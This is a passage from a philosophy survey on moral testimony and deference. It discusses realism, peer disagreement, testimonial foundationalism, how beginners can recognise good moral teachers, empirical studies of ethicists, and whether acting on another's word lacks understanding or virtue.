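McGrath presents the argument as a formidable puzzle for realism, not as a proof that realism is false. She suggests that realists could reply that people want to understand why acts are right as well as to know which acts are right. Hyun notes that the puzzle can also be used against the philosopher David Brink's defense of realism. Brink argued that realism fits ordinary moral practice, in which people argue as if there were right answers and admit that they may be mistaken. But in ordinary practice people are also reluctant to let others do their moral thinking, and realism seems to fit that reluctance badly.

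The simplest anti-realist explanation comes from *emotivism*, A. J. Ayer's view that moral sentences express feelings and are neither true nor false. If emotivism is right, John cannot get a true moral belief from Stephanie, because no moral beliefs are true. A simple *subjectivist*, who thinks that each person's moral statements report that person's own attitudes, can say something similar. If John asked Stephanie whether eating meat is wrong, it would be like asking her whether he enjoys olives.

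Hyun objects that emotivism makes too many cases of moral deference look problematic. If there are no moral truths, the drunk man gains nothing by asking the designated driver, and a four-year-old gains nothing by believing her father that it was wrong to steal her sister's toy. Yet virtually nobody finds these cases troubling. Many recent anti-realists of this kind also allow that moral judgements are true in a thin sense, in which "it is true that stealing is wrong" adds nothing to "stealing is wrong", so they can no longer say that John has no truth to learn. Guy Fletcher offers them a different explanation, that feelings such as guilt and resentment are hard to acquire on another person's word. That may well be true, but a realist can accept it too.

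Relativists don't escape the puzzle as easily as one might expect, either. Davia and Palmira point out that it affects anyone who thinks the answer to some moral question doesn't depend on whom one asks. This includes Korsgaard, who rejects realism but believes anyone who acts is committed to the same basic moral principle. The puzzle seems to affect Gilbert Harman's relativism as well. If right and wrong depend on a community's shared understanding, longtime members presumably know that understanding better than newcomers, and deferring to them should seem as ordinary as asking about local customs. Deference is clearly pointless only if each person sets their own moral standard.

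It is also unclear how widespread the unease is. Hyun reports that many of the philosophers and non-philosophers he has talked to do not share it, and McGrath has speculated that it may be common only in the relatively secular West. Sliwa suspects that some standard examples mislead because they feature people ignorant of something basic. Davia and Palmira discuss such a case, in which Dave takes Dana's word that torturing babies is wrong. It is alarming that Dave needed to ask, but once he had asked, ignoring the answer would have been much worse.

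### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira accept that pure moral deference is suspicious, but offer an explanation that doesn't cast doubt on moral facts. They use Thomas Kelly's definition of *epistemic peers*, people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. They argue that John and Stephanie are peers by stipulation, because McGrath had to exclude any difference in their knowledge of the non-moral facts or in how well their minds were working to make the case pure. Stephanie is therefore no better placed than John to judge the question, and Luc's geographer is a poor comparison because the geographer knows things that Luc does not.

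Adopting an equal's opinion wholesale would be odd on any subject. When a peer disagrees with you, some philosophers say you may keep your view, and others say you should move part of the way towards your peer's view or suspend judgement. None of these positions requires you simply to switch sides. If John has never thought about the question and so has no evidence, then Stephanie, as his peer, has none either, and he should not rely on her.

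An obvious reply is that Stephanie might have specifically moral evidence. Davia and Palmira answer that opponents of realism who use the puzzle can't give this reply, because such evidence would require the moral facts that the puzzle was supposed to cast doubt on. This is a good answer to those opponents, but it is less useful to realists who believe in irreducibly moral facts. Davia and Palmira concede that these realists also need a theory of how people detect such facts.

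The explanation also seems not to cover Ada's case. Two chess players can know the same rules, look at the same board and be equally sober, and one may still see a better move. Similarly, Ada and her teacher may know the same facts about farms, but the teacher may be better at judging how much animal suffering matters compared with a family meal. Davia and Palmira could reply that the two are then not peers, so Ada's deference isn't pure in their sense. They also allow that there may be moral experts to whom people can defer without suspicion. But many people would still feel uneasy about Ada, and that unease would need a different explanation. Hyun suggests that people dislike moral deference because it is unfair and bad for society.

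### A reason to think again

An equal's opinion can still be evidence. Suppose ten friends split a restaurant bill. One quickly calculates that each owes £17.88, but the other nine, who are just as good at arithmetic, all get £17.99. The first friend should become less confident in his answer even before anyone finds his mistake.

The example comes from Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*. *First-order evidence* bears on the question itself, here the size of each share. *Higher-order evidence* bears on whether someone has responded properly to the first-order evidence. Lee and colleagues explore a compromise view that moral testimony is never a good reason to form a moral judgement but is sometimes a good reason to revise one. Revising includes becoming more or less confident, or suspending judgement.

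Most arguments for pessimism leave room for this compromise. Some pessimists think a moral judgement should come with appropriate feelings, others that it should come with a grasp of the reasons. A woman who adopts her partner's view that euthanasia is sometimes permissible may have neither. Suppose instead that she has thought about euthanasia for herself, and becomes less sure of her view because an equally thoughtful friend disagrees. She has not acquired a new judgement that could lack feeling or understanding.

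Roger Crisp's worry about autonomy is harder to limit to testimony. He holds that a person who accepts moral testimony hands over control of their moral sensibility, and someone who loses confidence because a friend disagrees might seem to hand over some control too. Lee and colleagues reply that the friend's disagreement bears directly only on how reliable the person's own thinking is. If you learned that you made your last moral judgement under the influence of an undetectable drug that ruins people's reasoning, you should become much less confident in that judgement, and you would be exercising your autonomy rather than losing it.

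They find one possible limit specific to morality. In their example, Sally and Bertie are equally reliable judges of right and wrong, and both sincerely say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, but Bertie eats only steak and invests his spare money in factory farming. In their view, Bertie's opinion should count for less than Sally's, and perhaps for nothing. They tentatively explain this by saying that moral inquiry aims to get everyone to act rightly as well as judge rightly, and that listening to Bertie does nothing for that aim.

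They mention that a referee did not share this intuition, and the referee may have had a point. A doctor who smokes is no less reliable about what smoking does to the lungs. If Bertie is as reliable as Sally, his word is equally good evidence that eating meat is wrong, even if one dislikes hearing it from him. In real life, people like Bertie are suspect partly because they may be unreliable or insincere, but in the example he is both reliable and sincere.

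The compromise offers little to beginners, who have few judgements to revise and may not form new ones on another's word. It would condemn how Ada and Ben came by their beliefs about meat. Ada never weighed the evidence, so Ben's disagreement could not show her that she had misjudged it, and could at most make her doubt her teacher.

### Testimony all the way down

Erich Jones takes almost the opposite position. His *testimonial foundationalism* has two parts. The first is that when someone says an act is wrong, the hearer thereby has some justification for believing it, even without other evidence, though further information may defeat that justification. The second is that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. Jones doesn't claim to have shown that this view is true, only that philosophers have dismissed it too quickly.

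The first part starts from ordinary facts. A young child whose teacher tells her that Jupiter is the largest planet seems justified in believing it, though she knows nothing about the teacher's reliability. Adults ask strangers for directions on much the same basis. Jones then adapts an example from Karen Jones to a hiring committee, where Jimmy cannot detect signs of sexism in job applicants and relies on female colleagues who can. If people can learn about planets and streets from what others tell them, Jones sees no reason why Jimmy cannot learn from his colleagues that an applicant is sexist.

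For the second part, Jones compares testimony with other proposed sources of moral knowledge. Philosophers who appeal to intuition or a kind of perception must explain what these are and how they give us access to moral facts, whereas nobody doubts that people tell each other things. Jones admits that this is a weak consideration and puts more weight on moral education.

Mathematics has had prodigies such as Srinivasa Ramanujan and Terence Tao, and music has had them too, but morality seems to have none. No child has written anything like Kant's *Groundwork*, and adults don't ask ten-year-olds for moral advice. If people could reach moral knowledge by intuition or careful reasoning alone, a few gifted children should have done so early. Babies do seem to make moral judgements from about six months, but Jones denies that a disposition to judge amounts to knowledge. He argues that if moral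 justification comes only from other people, we should expect there to be no moral prodigies. His theory also explains how someone with no education in philosophy can know from their mother's word that kicking dogs for fun is wrong, and why so many cultures use proverbs and children's stories to teach morals.

The argument from prodigies is ingenious but not very strong. Diplomacy and medicine also seem to lack prodigies, though knowledge in those fields doesn't come from testimony alone, because good judgement in them takes years of dealing with people. Jones considers the reply that moral wisdom takes experience, and thinks it awkward for intuitionists, who explain moral and mathematical knowledge with the same theory. But a child can do a lot of number theory without having seen a marriage fail or a friend lie. It's also unclear that Jones's own theory rules prodigies out. A child with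 a superb memory and wise, talkative parents could have heard a great deal of moral testimony by the age of ten. If adults still wouldn't go to her for advice, moral wisdom probably requires something besides being told.

Most philosophers have dismissed the view that moral knowledge comes only from testimony because of an objection about the first person to say anything about morals. Jones calls him Ugg. Ugg tells Grugg that it is wrong to harm fellow cave dwellers, and Grugg believes him. It seems that Ugg must already have had moral knowledge to pass it on. But nobody had told him anything about morals, and on this theory he could not have learned it any other way. Moral knowledge therefore could not rest on testimony "all the way down", as Tristram McPherson put it.

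Jones replies that the objection assumes speakers can only pass on knowledge they already have. He borrows a counterexample from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teacher has to teach evolution and accurately presents the best evidence for it, although her religion prevents her from believing it. Her pupils can learn that the theory is true, even though she doesn't know it herself.

Another of Lackey's examples is meant to answer the objection that the teacher at least has good evidence in front of her, and so could have known. Doctors wrongly tell Hans that an operation on his brain will make him hallucinate trees. On his way home he sees a real tree and mentions it to his friend Bruno, who knows nothing about the operation. Hans isn't justified in believing that there is a tree, because he has good reason to distrust his eyes. But Bruno has no reason to distrust Hans's eyes, so his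 belief seems justified. Jones concludes that testimony can create justification that the speaker lacked. On this view, Grugg can gain moral knowledge from Ugg as long as Ugg is reliable, even if Ugg neither knows nor is justified in believing anything about morals.

The examples show that a speaker need not know what they tell others, but not that a chain of testimony can begin without any connection to the facts. Biologists discovered the evidence for evolution by studying living things and fossils, and Hans's eyes were working. In both cases something other than testimony connects what the speaker says with the facts. If Ugg is reliable about right and wrong, something presumably connects him with the moral facts too, and it is hard to see why that connection couldn't also justify his own beliefs. If nothing connects him with the moral facts, he is reliable only by luck.

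Jones treats this as a separate problem. Explaining what justifies moral beliefs is different from explaining why anyone should expect them to be true, given, for example, that evolution shaped them and may have favoured useful beliefs over true ones. Intuitionists and believers in moral perception also have to explain why moral beliefs should be true, and Jones thinks he can use whatever answer works for them. One candidate is David Enoch's proposal of a "pre-established harmony", on which moral beliefs and moral facts broadly agree. Everyone arguably has this problem, but someone who relies on intuition can at least try to say how intuition puts people in touch with moral facts. A defender of testimony has to look elsewhere for the answer, because testimony puts people in touch with other people.

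### Ben, if his teacher is wrong

Jones's theory gives a pupil with a bad teacher a partial defence. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, but Ben's teacher told him it was permissible. Ben was still justified in believing this, just as a traveller is justified in following directions from a stranger who turns out to be mistaken. He was not foolish or careless to trust his teacher.

But the theory gives Ada the same justification for the opposite belief, so it cannot show either of them which teacher to trust. If Ben hears what Ada's teacher says, he has testimony on both sides, and he could perhaps look for inconsistencies. If his teacher also taught him that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, he can ask how that fits with what she says about meat. This is a real check, and the theory allows it. But it fails if the teacher's errors are consistent with each other, and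 even when it works, it doesn't show which of the two teachings to give up. On Jones's view, Ben has no basic source of moral justification other than testimony, so he would have to ask someone else.

Asking more people could even make things worse. Jones describes what he calls *justification laundering*, in which someone makes an unfounded claim, hears it back from others, and so becomes justified in believing it. He replies that other theories allow similar tricks. If beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, someone with inconsistent beliefs could drop one at random and become justified in holding the rest. This reply shows that rival theories have a similar problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is harmless. If everyone in Ben's town learned about meat from the same teacher, Ben could ask fifty neighbours and hear her opinion fifty times. Lee and colleagues, following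 Kelly, note that further testimony should add no weight if it isn't independent of testimony one has already considered.

Even if moral beliefs generally matched the moral facts, Ben could not tell from this whether his own teacher was an exception. Elizabeth Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, agrees that people can gain moral knowledge from others but argues that a false moral belief does not excuse someone who acts wrongly because of it. If she is right, Ben could be justified in believing his teacher and still be to blame for what he eats.

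## How can a beginner tell a good moral teacher from a bad one?

Ben may have been reasonable to trust his teacher and still have ended up with a bad one. The *recognition problem* is that a beginner who wants to do better than luck has to recognise a good moral teacher, and it is hard to see how she could when she lacks the knowledge that makes the teacher good.

A related problem appears as early as Plato's *Meno*. After Socrates has found fault with each of his attempts to define virtue, Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that nobody can search for what he already knows, because he has no need to, or for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for. In the *Charmides*, Socrates reasons in a similar way about experts and concludes that only a doctor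 can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

Kant warns in the *Groundwork* against deriving morality from examples. He writes that people must compare even "the Holy One of the Gospel" with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as holy. Examples can encourage people by showing that what morality requires is possible, but they can't be the original source of the requirement. Kant thought that every person's own reason supplies the ideal, so the comparison did not trouble him. It is more troubling for someone like Ada, who got much of her ideal from the teacher she is judging.

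### The weak premise

The recognition problem can be set out as an argument:

1. A beginner can do better than luck in choosing a moral teacher only if she can recognise a good one.
2. To recognise a good one, she must check whether the teacher's moral judgements are correct.
3. To check them, she must know as much about right and wrong as the teacher does.
4. Someone who knows that much doesn't need the teacher.

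It follows that people who need a moral teacher can't recognise one.

The third premise is the weak one, and the *Meno* contains a counterexample. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks an uneducated slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that its area is sixteen square feet, when it should be eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. The correct answer is the length of the first square's diagonal. The boy couldn't have found it unaided, but he could tell by counting that his two answers were wrong. He could have rejected a travelling expert's claim that the answer was three feet in the same way.

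Most people seem to have some basic moral knowledge comparable to knowing how to count. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, observes that nearly everyone, however badly they behave, knows there is some reason not to deceive or injure people and some reason to keep promises. If Ada's teacher told her to break her promises whenever it suited her, Ada could notice that something was wrong without being the teacher's equal.

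### Cholbi's credentials problem

Cholbi is nevertheless pessimistic about finding moral experts. In an earlier paper he argued that, whether or not moral experts exist, the people who need them cannot identify them. He reasoned that experts do not need another expert's advice, and everyone else knows too little to tell whether advice about a complex moral situation is correct. He calls this the *credentials problem*.

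The restriction to complex situations matters because nobody consults an expert about easy questions, such as whether promises matter. According to Cholbi, people look for moral experts when a case is new to them, or when their reactions to it conflict and they can't reconcile them with what they think about similar cases. Shared moral knowledge usually doesn't settle such cases, so Ada can test a teacher on easy questions, but not as readily on the hard ones she wants help with.

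Checking whether teachers live by their own advice does not seem to be enough to tell good ones from bad ones, because fanatics live by their own advice too. Cholbi thinks that someone who gave excellent advice and was unmoved by it would not be a true moral expert, but he denies that adding this requirement solves the problem.

Asking teachers to explain their judgments also helps less than a beginner might expect. Cholbi considers the *particularism* of the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who denies that moral knowledge can be reduced to principles and thinks that a consideration in favour of one act may count against another. If Dancy is right, someone could judge every case correctly without having a general principle to support her judgments. Other experts would find her reliable, but the people who needed her advice would not know how far to trust it, and might well prefer a worse judge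 who had a neat theory.

### Goldman's five tests

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between rival experts in any field, and suggested five kinds of evidence. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence (as shown by evidence such as degrees and appointments), their interests and biases, and their track records. Martin Hoffmann has applied similar tests to morality and concluded that none of them works. He admits that this sounds odd, given that moral experts sit on ethics committees, but he thinks the oddity disappears once it is clear which tasks such experts can perform.

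If Ada can judge a teacher's arguments for herself, she is no longer relying on the teacher's word. Goldman thought that a novice who can't do this might still notice which expert copes better with objections. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, doubts that this is even weak evidence. A scientist debating a flat-earther has to stick to the facts, while the flat-earther can draw on an endless supply of bad arguments that sound plausible. Ethics has a similar problem. Julia Driver has suggested that people can identify moral experts as they identify experts on art, by how convincing they find the experts' explanations, but a clever teacher can convincingly explain why the pupil may do what he already wanted to do.

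*Agreement* is weak evidence if the people who agree all learned from the same source, as Ben's fifty neighbours might have done. A pupil in a slaveholding society who counted the respected authorities on each side would have found most of them wrong about slavery. *Appraisal by other experts* doesn't solve the problem, because the beginner then has to know which appraisers to trust. The same is true in medicine, but there people can eventually see whether a doctor's patients get better.

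The test of *interests and biases* does better, and here Hoffmann's conclusion seems too strong. Harris notes that a layperson who cannot follow climate data can easily understand why someone with ties to the oil industry might deny climate change. If Ben learned that his teacher owned a share in a slaughterhouse, he would have a reason to trust her less about meat, even if he did not know whether eating meat is wrong. The test is limited because nearly everyone who eats meat has some interest in its being permissible. It can also be unclear what counts as a bias. If Ada's teacher is very fond of animals, people will disagree about whether her fondness helps her recognise their suffering or distorts her judgement, depending on how much they think animals matter.

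Another sign Harris discusses is whether experts take opposing views seriously and admit their mistakes. These are real virtues, but people can fake them, and good experts often seem to lack them. A biologist who has answered the same creationist objection forty times may sound closed-minded the next time she hears it. Harris adds that experts who tried to look more open-minded would either be insincere or become worse at their work. A moral teacher can fake humility just as easily by confessing to small faults that don't harm their reputation.

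The remaining test is a teacher's *track record*. People can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window the next day. Even outside ethics the test doesn't always work, because historians make few predictions and climate scientists make predictions that take decades to check. McGrath raises a further difficulty for ethics, which is that checking a teacher's record seems to require moral judgements of one's own. Sliwa replies that people have no independent check on their own moral judgement either, but this doesn't tell a beginner which of two teachers to choose.

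### Judging advisers by what happens to people

Amber Riaz argues that moral advisers have track records that ordinary people can check. She imagines a traditional, close-knit community where people know a great deal about each other's lives. Someone with a problem follows an adviser's advice, and afterwards her life goes noticeably better or worse, although nothing else important has changed. Riaz calls these changes *feedback*. The neighbours use common knowledge about human life and what they know about her situation to work out whether the advice was right. If an adviser turns out to be right in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation is that she has moral knowledge.

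The neighbours have to make some moral judgements. They must be able to see, for instance, that a woman who no longer lives in fear of her husband is better off. But Riaz thinks such judgements are too elementary to make the adviser unnecessary, because people who can recognise a good outcome once it has happened may have had no idea how to bring it about. Similarly, the slave boy could check a square once Socrates had drawn it. This is a direct answer to the third premise of the recognition argument and, within its limits, a good one.

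But suppose an adviser in Ben's town tells people with ageing parents to move away and stop visiting. Her clients sleep better, save money and quarrel less with their spouses, while their parents sit alone. If the neighbours look only at her clients' lives, she has an excellent record. An honest adviser may have a poor record by that measure. If she advises a nurse to report a dangerous surgeon, the nurse may do the right thing and still lose her job and most of her friends. Riaz grants that what is morally good often differs from what is good for the person who does it.

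If the neighbours looked at everyone the advice affects, they would notice the lonely parents, and nobody needs a moral theory to see that loneliness is bad. But they would still have to weigh the parents' loneliness against the children's relief, which may be the very question the children brought to the adviser. They would also need to know whose lives to include. If Ada gives up meat on her teacher's advice, her own life may hardly change, and the animals have the most at stake. Her teacher and Ben's disagree mainly about whether, and how much, the animals' suffering should count.

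Teachers can also influence how their followers interpret the results. A sect that teaches its members to value obedience above everything will have members who say their lives have improved. Outsiders can sometimes see that they haven't, so the check works best for people who are not yet pupils.

### Are ethics professors better teachers?

A beginner looking for formal qualifications would probably turn to academics who specialise in ethics, and Lohmar (2021) argues in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* that she would be right to. Someone deciding how much to give to charity will often put off the decision while she collects facts, compares similar cases, asks whether she is being selfish and talks to people she respects. She waits because she expects her later self to judge better. Moral philosophers do the same things for much longer, with training in argument, a large literature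 and colleagues who look for their mistakes. Lohmar concludes that they are more reliable about morality than the average person.

The argument is attractive because a beginner can tell whether someone has prepared carefully without knowing the right answer. Philosophers tend to agree with its conclusion. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. But they were judging their own profession's training, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

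Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years looking for signs that ethicists behave better than other people. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), they sent a survey to 980 professors in five American states. The 573 who replied were 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They first rated various kinds of conduct on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own conduct.

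The answers about meat were the most striking. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and only 19 per cent of the professors in other subjects. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors. The ethicists were more likely to say they ate no mammal meat at all (27 per cent, compared with 20 and 13 per cent). Some people probably understated how much meat they ate. Of those who said they ate it at one meal a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the previous evening, when the most that would fit their claim is about 14 per cent, or one evening in seven.

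On other matters the ethicists behaved much like their colleagues. State records showed that they voted 1.09 times a year on average, compared with 1.12 for other philosophers and 1.11 for professors in other subjects. They were more likely than professors in other subjects to call giving blood good, but no more likely to give it. About 11 per cent of them spoke to their mothers less than once a month, roughly the same as other philosophers and twice the rate of professors in other subjects. *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a later survey by Schwitzgebel and Rust of their research, reports the general finding that ethicists on average behave no differently from other professors.

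This doesn't show that ethicists are poor judges of right and wrong. Driver distinguishes people who judge moral questions well, people who behave well and people who analyse morality well, comparing them to fluent speakers of a language, good poets in it and experts on its grammar. One possibility Schwitzgebel and Rust consider is that ethicists have discovered something about the ethics of eating meat but failed to act on it. But Ada cannot use their opinions about meat to find out whether they judge well. If eating meat is wrong, the ethicists have seen something that most of their colleagues have missed, and if it is permissible, ethicists are mistaken more often than their colleagues.

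Other experiments tested ethicists' judgement more directly by checking whether irrelevant factors changed it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read a series of moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave the philosophers a better chance to avoid this effect. It compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

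Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one, somebody can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path or, in a different version, by dropping a person through a trapdoor into its path. Most people think that pushing is worse than flipping the switch. But 24 per cent of participants rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they read about the switch first, and 45 per cent did when they read about the push first. With the trapdoor, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent.

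Philosophers were no less affected by the order than anyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts the same when the switch came first and 56 per cent did when it came second. The change was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42 to 52 per cent, but with only 99 specialists the difference may be due to chance. Half of the participants had to wait and were asked to consider how they would respond to other versions of the story. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much.

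Wording mattered too. A disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32 per cent of the philosophers preferred the gamble. When the same options described how many would die, 79 per cent did. For the other academics the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. (These figures also include a version about a nuclear accident, with slightly different numbers.)

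Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by these results, and say they would still not expect the most eminent writers on such cases to be so easily swayed. In 2012 they found that the order of the stories affected whether philosophers accepted the *doctrine of double effect*, the view that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the newer study, the order made no detectable difference. Rating a puzzle within a minute or two is also very different from giving advice after a year's work on a subject, the kind of preparation Lohmar has in mind.

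A doctorate in ethics is therefore good evidence that its holder knows the arguments and can spot a bad one, but a beginner shouldn't take it as evidence of unusually good conduct or steadier reactions to hard cases. For someone like Ada, an ethicist may be most useful as a critic of what other teachers tell her.

### People one admires

A beginner could also start with good people and leave credentials and theories until later. Linda Zagzebski takes this approach. She thinks people identify moral *exemplars* through admiration. Like Adams, she uses water as her model. Just as people could point to a lake and say that water was stuff like that, they can point to Socrates or a heroic rescuer and say that a good person is someone like that, and find out afterwards what makes such people good. She asks only that the admiration survive reflection. If she is right, Kant was wrong to think that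 people need an ideal of perfection first, because they get the ideal from the people they admire.

Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, proposes that moral philosophy start from what moral exemplars say. Philosophers usually test their theories against their own intuitions, but Arridge argues that a person's moral intuitions are only as reliable as the person is virtuous. Experts in many fields have more reliable intuitions than other people, and Arridge sees no reason why morality should be an exception. The moral experts would be morally admirable people, most of whom probably work outside universities. Arridge also thinks such people are easier to identify than critics suppose.

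An obvious objection is that people learn whom to admire from their teachers. In one society boys grow up admiring warriors who never forgive an insult, and in another they admire monks who forgive everything. Arridge's thesis unintentionally gives an example when it cites watching a colleague enjoy a rump steak as evidence that philosophers often fall short of virtue. Ada might agree, but Ben would see nothing wrong with eating steak. Reflection may not remove the difference, because each of them would reflect using values they had already learned. Chemists could show people that some of the clear liquid they had been calling water was something else, but we have no comparable test for whether a person is admirable.

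The objection can be taken too far, though. People brought up to hate an enemy have sometimes been moved by an enemy's kindness. People can also discover that they have admired the wrong person. Zagzebski's own examples of admirable people included Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, the year after his death, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche reported that he had sexually exploited at least six women to whom he gave spiritual guidance. Thoughtful people had admired him for decades, so admiration had not protected anyone. But once the facts were known, nobody needed a moral theory or a better teacher to see that they had misjudged him.

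### What a beginner can rule out

Most beginners know about as much as Vanier's admirers needed to know. They can recognise plain cruelty and exploitation, and can often find out whether a teacher lies to her pupils or profits from her teaching. They can notice when she contradicts herself or gets checkable facts wrong. With some patience, they can see what becomes of her followers and the people around them. None of this requires as much moral knowledge as a good teacher has, so the third premise is false. A beginner who uses these tests can choose better than chance.

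These tests are much better at exposing bad teachers than at confirming good ones. Suppose that half of all moral teachers are good, and that 90 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones would pass a beginner's tests. The chance that a teacher is good then falls from 50 per cent to 20 if she fails, but rises only to 60 if she passes. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because many bad teachers are kind, honest and sensible about everything a beginner can check. Howell suggests that a pupil can test a teacher in one area and then trust her in another. This works only if someone who is right about promises, for example, is more likely to be right about animals. That may be so, but a beginner has little way of finding out how much more likely.

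Privacy makes the tests even weaker. Riaz's neighbours can see how advice turns out because they know each other's business, but a pupil who knows her teacher only from books, sermons or recordings sees what the teacher has chosen to show. It helps her to look for people who have lived or worked with the teacher, especially those who have left.

A beginner also can't easily detect a mistake that her whole community makes, because she learned from that community what cruelty looks like and whose suffering matters. Someone raised among slaveholders might have applied all these tests carefully and still chosen the kindest slaveholder in the district as her teacher. How people come to question the morality they were raised in is a separate issue, and so is how to choose between teachers who both seem qualified. Ada and Ben face the second issue. As far as either can tell, both teachers are honest,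 know the facts about farming and have nothing to gain from their answers, so the tests give no reason to dismiss either one.

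## What is missing when someone does right only on another's word?

Howell imagines a phone app, Google Morals, that people know to be reliable. A user types in a question, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal, and gets the right answer. A beginner with this app would not have to worry about choosing a bad teacher. Nobody thinks less of a visitor to New York for using Google Maps, but Howell, like many others, feels that something is wrong with a person who gets her moral beliefs from Google Morals, even though those beliefs are true.

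Eleanor, from Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is a more ordinary case. She has recently realised that eating meat raises moral issues, but instead of thinking about them she asks a friend, and takes the friend's word that it is wrong. If the friend is right and Eleanor gives up meat, she does the right thing, and may even know that it is right. Most philosophers who still find her behaviour unsatisfactory accept this, and so hold what Hopkins calls an unusability view, but they disagree about what she lacks.

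### Understanding and moral worth

According to Hills, Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She has her friend's verdict that eating meat is wrong, but not the six abilities that would let her explain it and judge similar cases. She would have trouble with the similar cases first. If someone offers her oysters, which may well feel no pain, she has to ask her friend again, because she can't tell whether the verdict covers them. It does if eating meat is wrong because of the killing, but not if it's wrong because of the suffering.

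Eleanor's friend could also have told her the reason. Sliwa points out that a person can learn from someone else both that an act is wrong and that it is wrong because it is cruel. On Hills's account, Eleanor would then know why eating meat is wrong without yet understanding why, because she might still be unable to apply the reason to a new case. People learn to do this mainly by practising, as they learn to ride a bicycle. Students of physics do depend on textbooks and lectures for their understanding, as Sliwa observes, but as Fileva replies, a student who has come to see why a claim is true no longer believes it on the lecturer's word.

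In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa offers a rival account, on which moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. Someone who remembers a public humiliation may understand what is wrong with mocking a pupil in front of the class better than a colleague who can explain it more fluently. Sliwa's account makes little difference for Eleanor, because an experience is no easier to pass on by testimony than an ability.

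Hills thinks the missing understanding matters because it enables a person to judge new cases correctly and allows her actions to have *moral worth*, the credit an agent earns for doing right for the reasons that make the act right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it is right. He isn't selfish, but he acts on another person's word and not on the reasons that make honest dealing right, so Hills concludes that his right action has no moral worth. The same would be true of Eleanor when she turns down a steak.

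Howell thinks this argument rests on a mistake. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which seems a good reason. Hills's defenders can reply that the wrongness of lying is not what makes lying wrong. If lies are wrong because of what they do to the people who believe them, Sally is responding to a verdict about lying and not to those people. Her honesty still seems to have some moral worth, since she may tell the truth even when doing so harms her greatly. But moral worth plausibly comes in degrees, and people who defer, as Sally does, seem to deserve less credit than someone who also sees what a lie would do to the listener.

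Julia Markovits denies even this in some cases. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts for a good reason, and Markovits thinks someone who acts on moral testimony can too. Hills answers that Markovits then has trouble distinguishing the doctor, who responds to evidence about the medicine, from the patient, who responds to the doctor.

A harder problem for Hills is that people often make moral judgements they can't explain. Few can say, for instance, why it seems worse to push a man in front of a runaway boxcar than to divert it towards him. Fileva observes that hardly anyone, even among philosophers, expects people to withhold such judgements until they can explain them. If the only problem with deference were a lack of understanding, trusting one's own unexplained reactions should seem just as bad.

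### Weakened virtue

Howell invents two characters to show that Hills has left something out. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral reactions of his own. He asks Google Morals whether it is bad to cause pain unnecessarily, and can then apply the answer and argue from it as well as anyone. Ursula is poor at explaining her moral judgements and at following complicated arguments about them, but she reliably does the right thing, feels as she should and gives others good advice. By Howell's count she lacks four of Hills's six abilities, yet she has something admirable that Urkel, despite his understanding, does not.

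Howell thinks someone who does right only on another's word lacks virtue, or a large part of it. A virtue is a lasting disposition to act, feel and judge in certain ways, and these parts support one another. A generous person notices who needs help, gives it and is glad to have given it. A belief from Google Morals may lack these connections. Someone who learns from the app that she should give away more of her money may have no wish to do so, and may feel a pang of loss each time she does. Howell compares her to a person who believes on good authority that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work but feels nothing when he hears it. The app's user also can't see what supports her new belief, so she may not notice when it conflicts with her other beliefs.

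Having to ask can also reveal a fault the person already had. We wouldn't think badly of someone's character because she didn't know the way from New York to Boston, but if she didn't know whether suffering was bad, we would suspect that other people's suffering had never troubled her.

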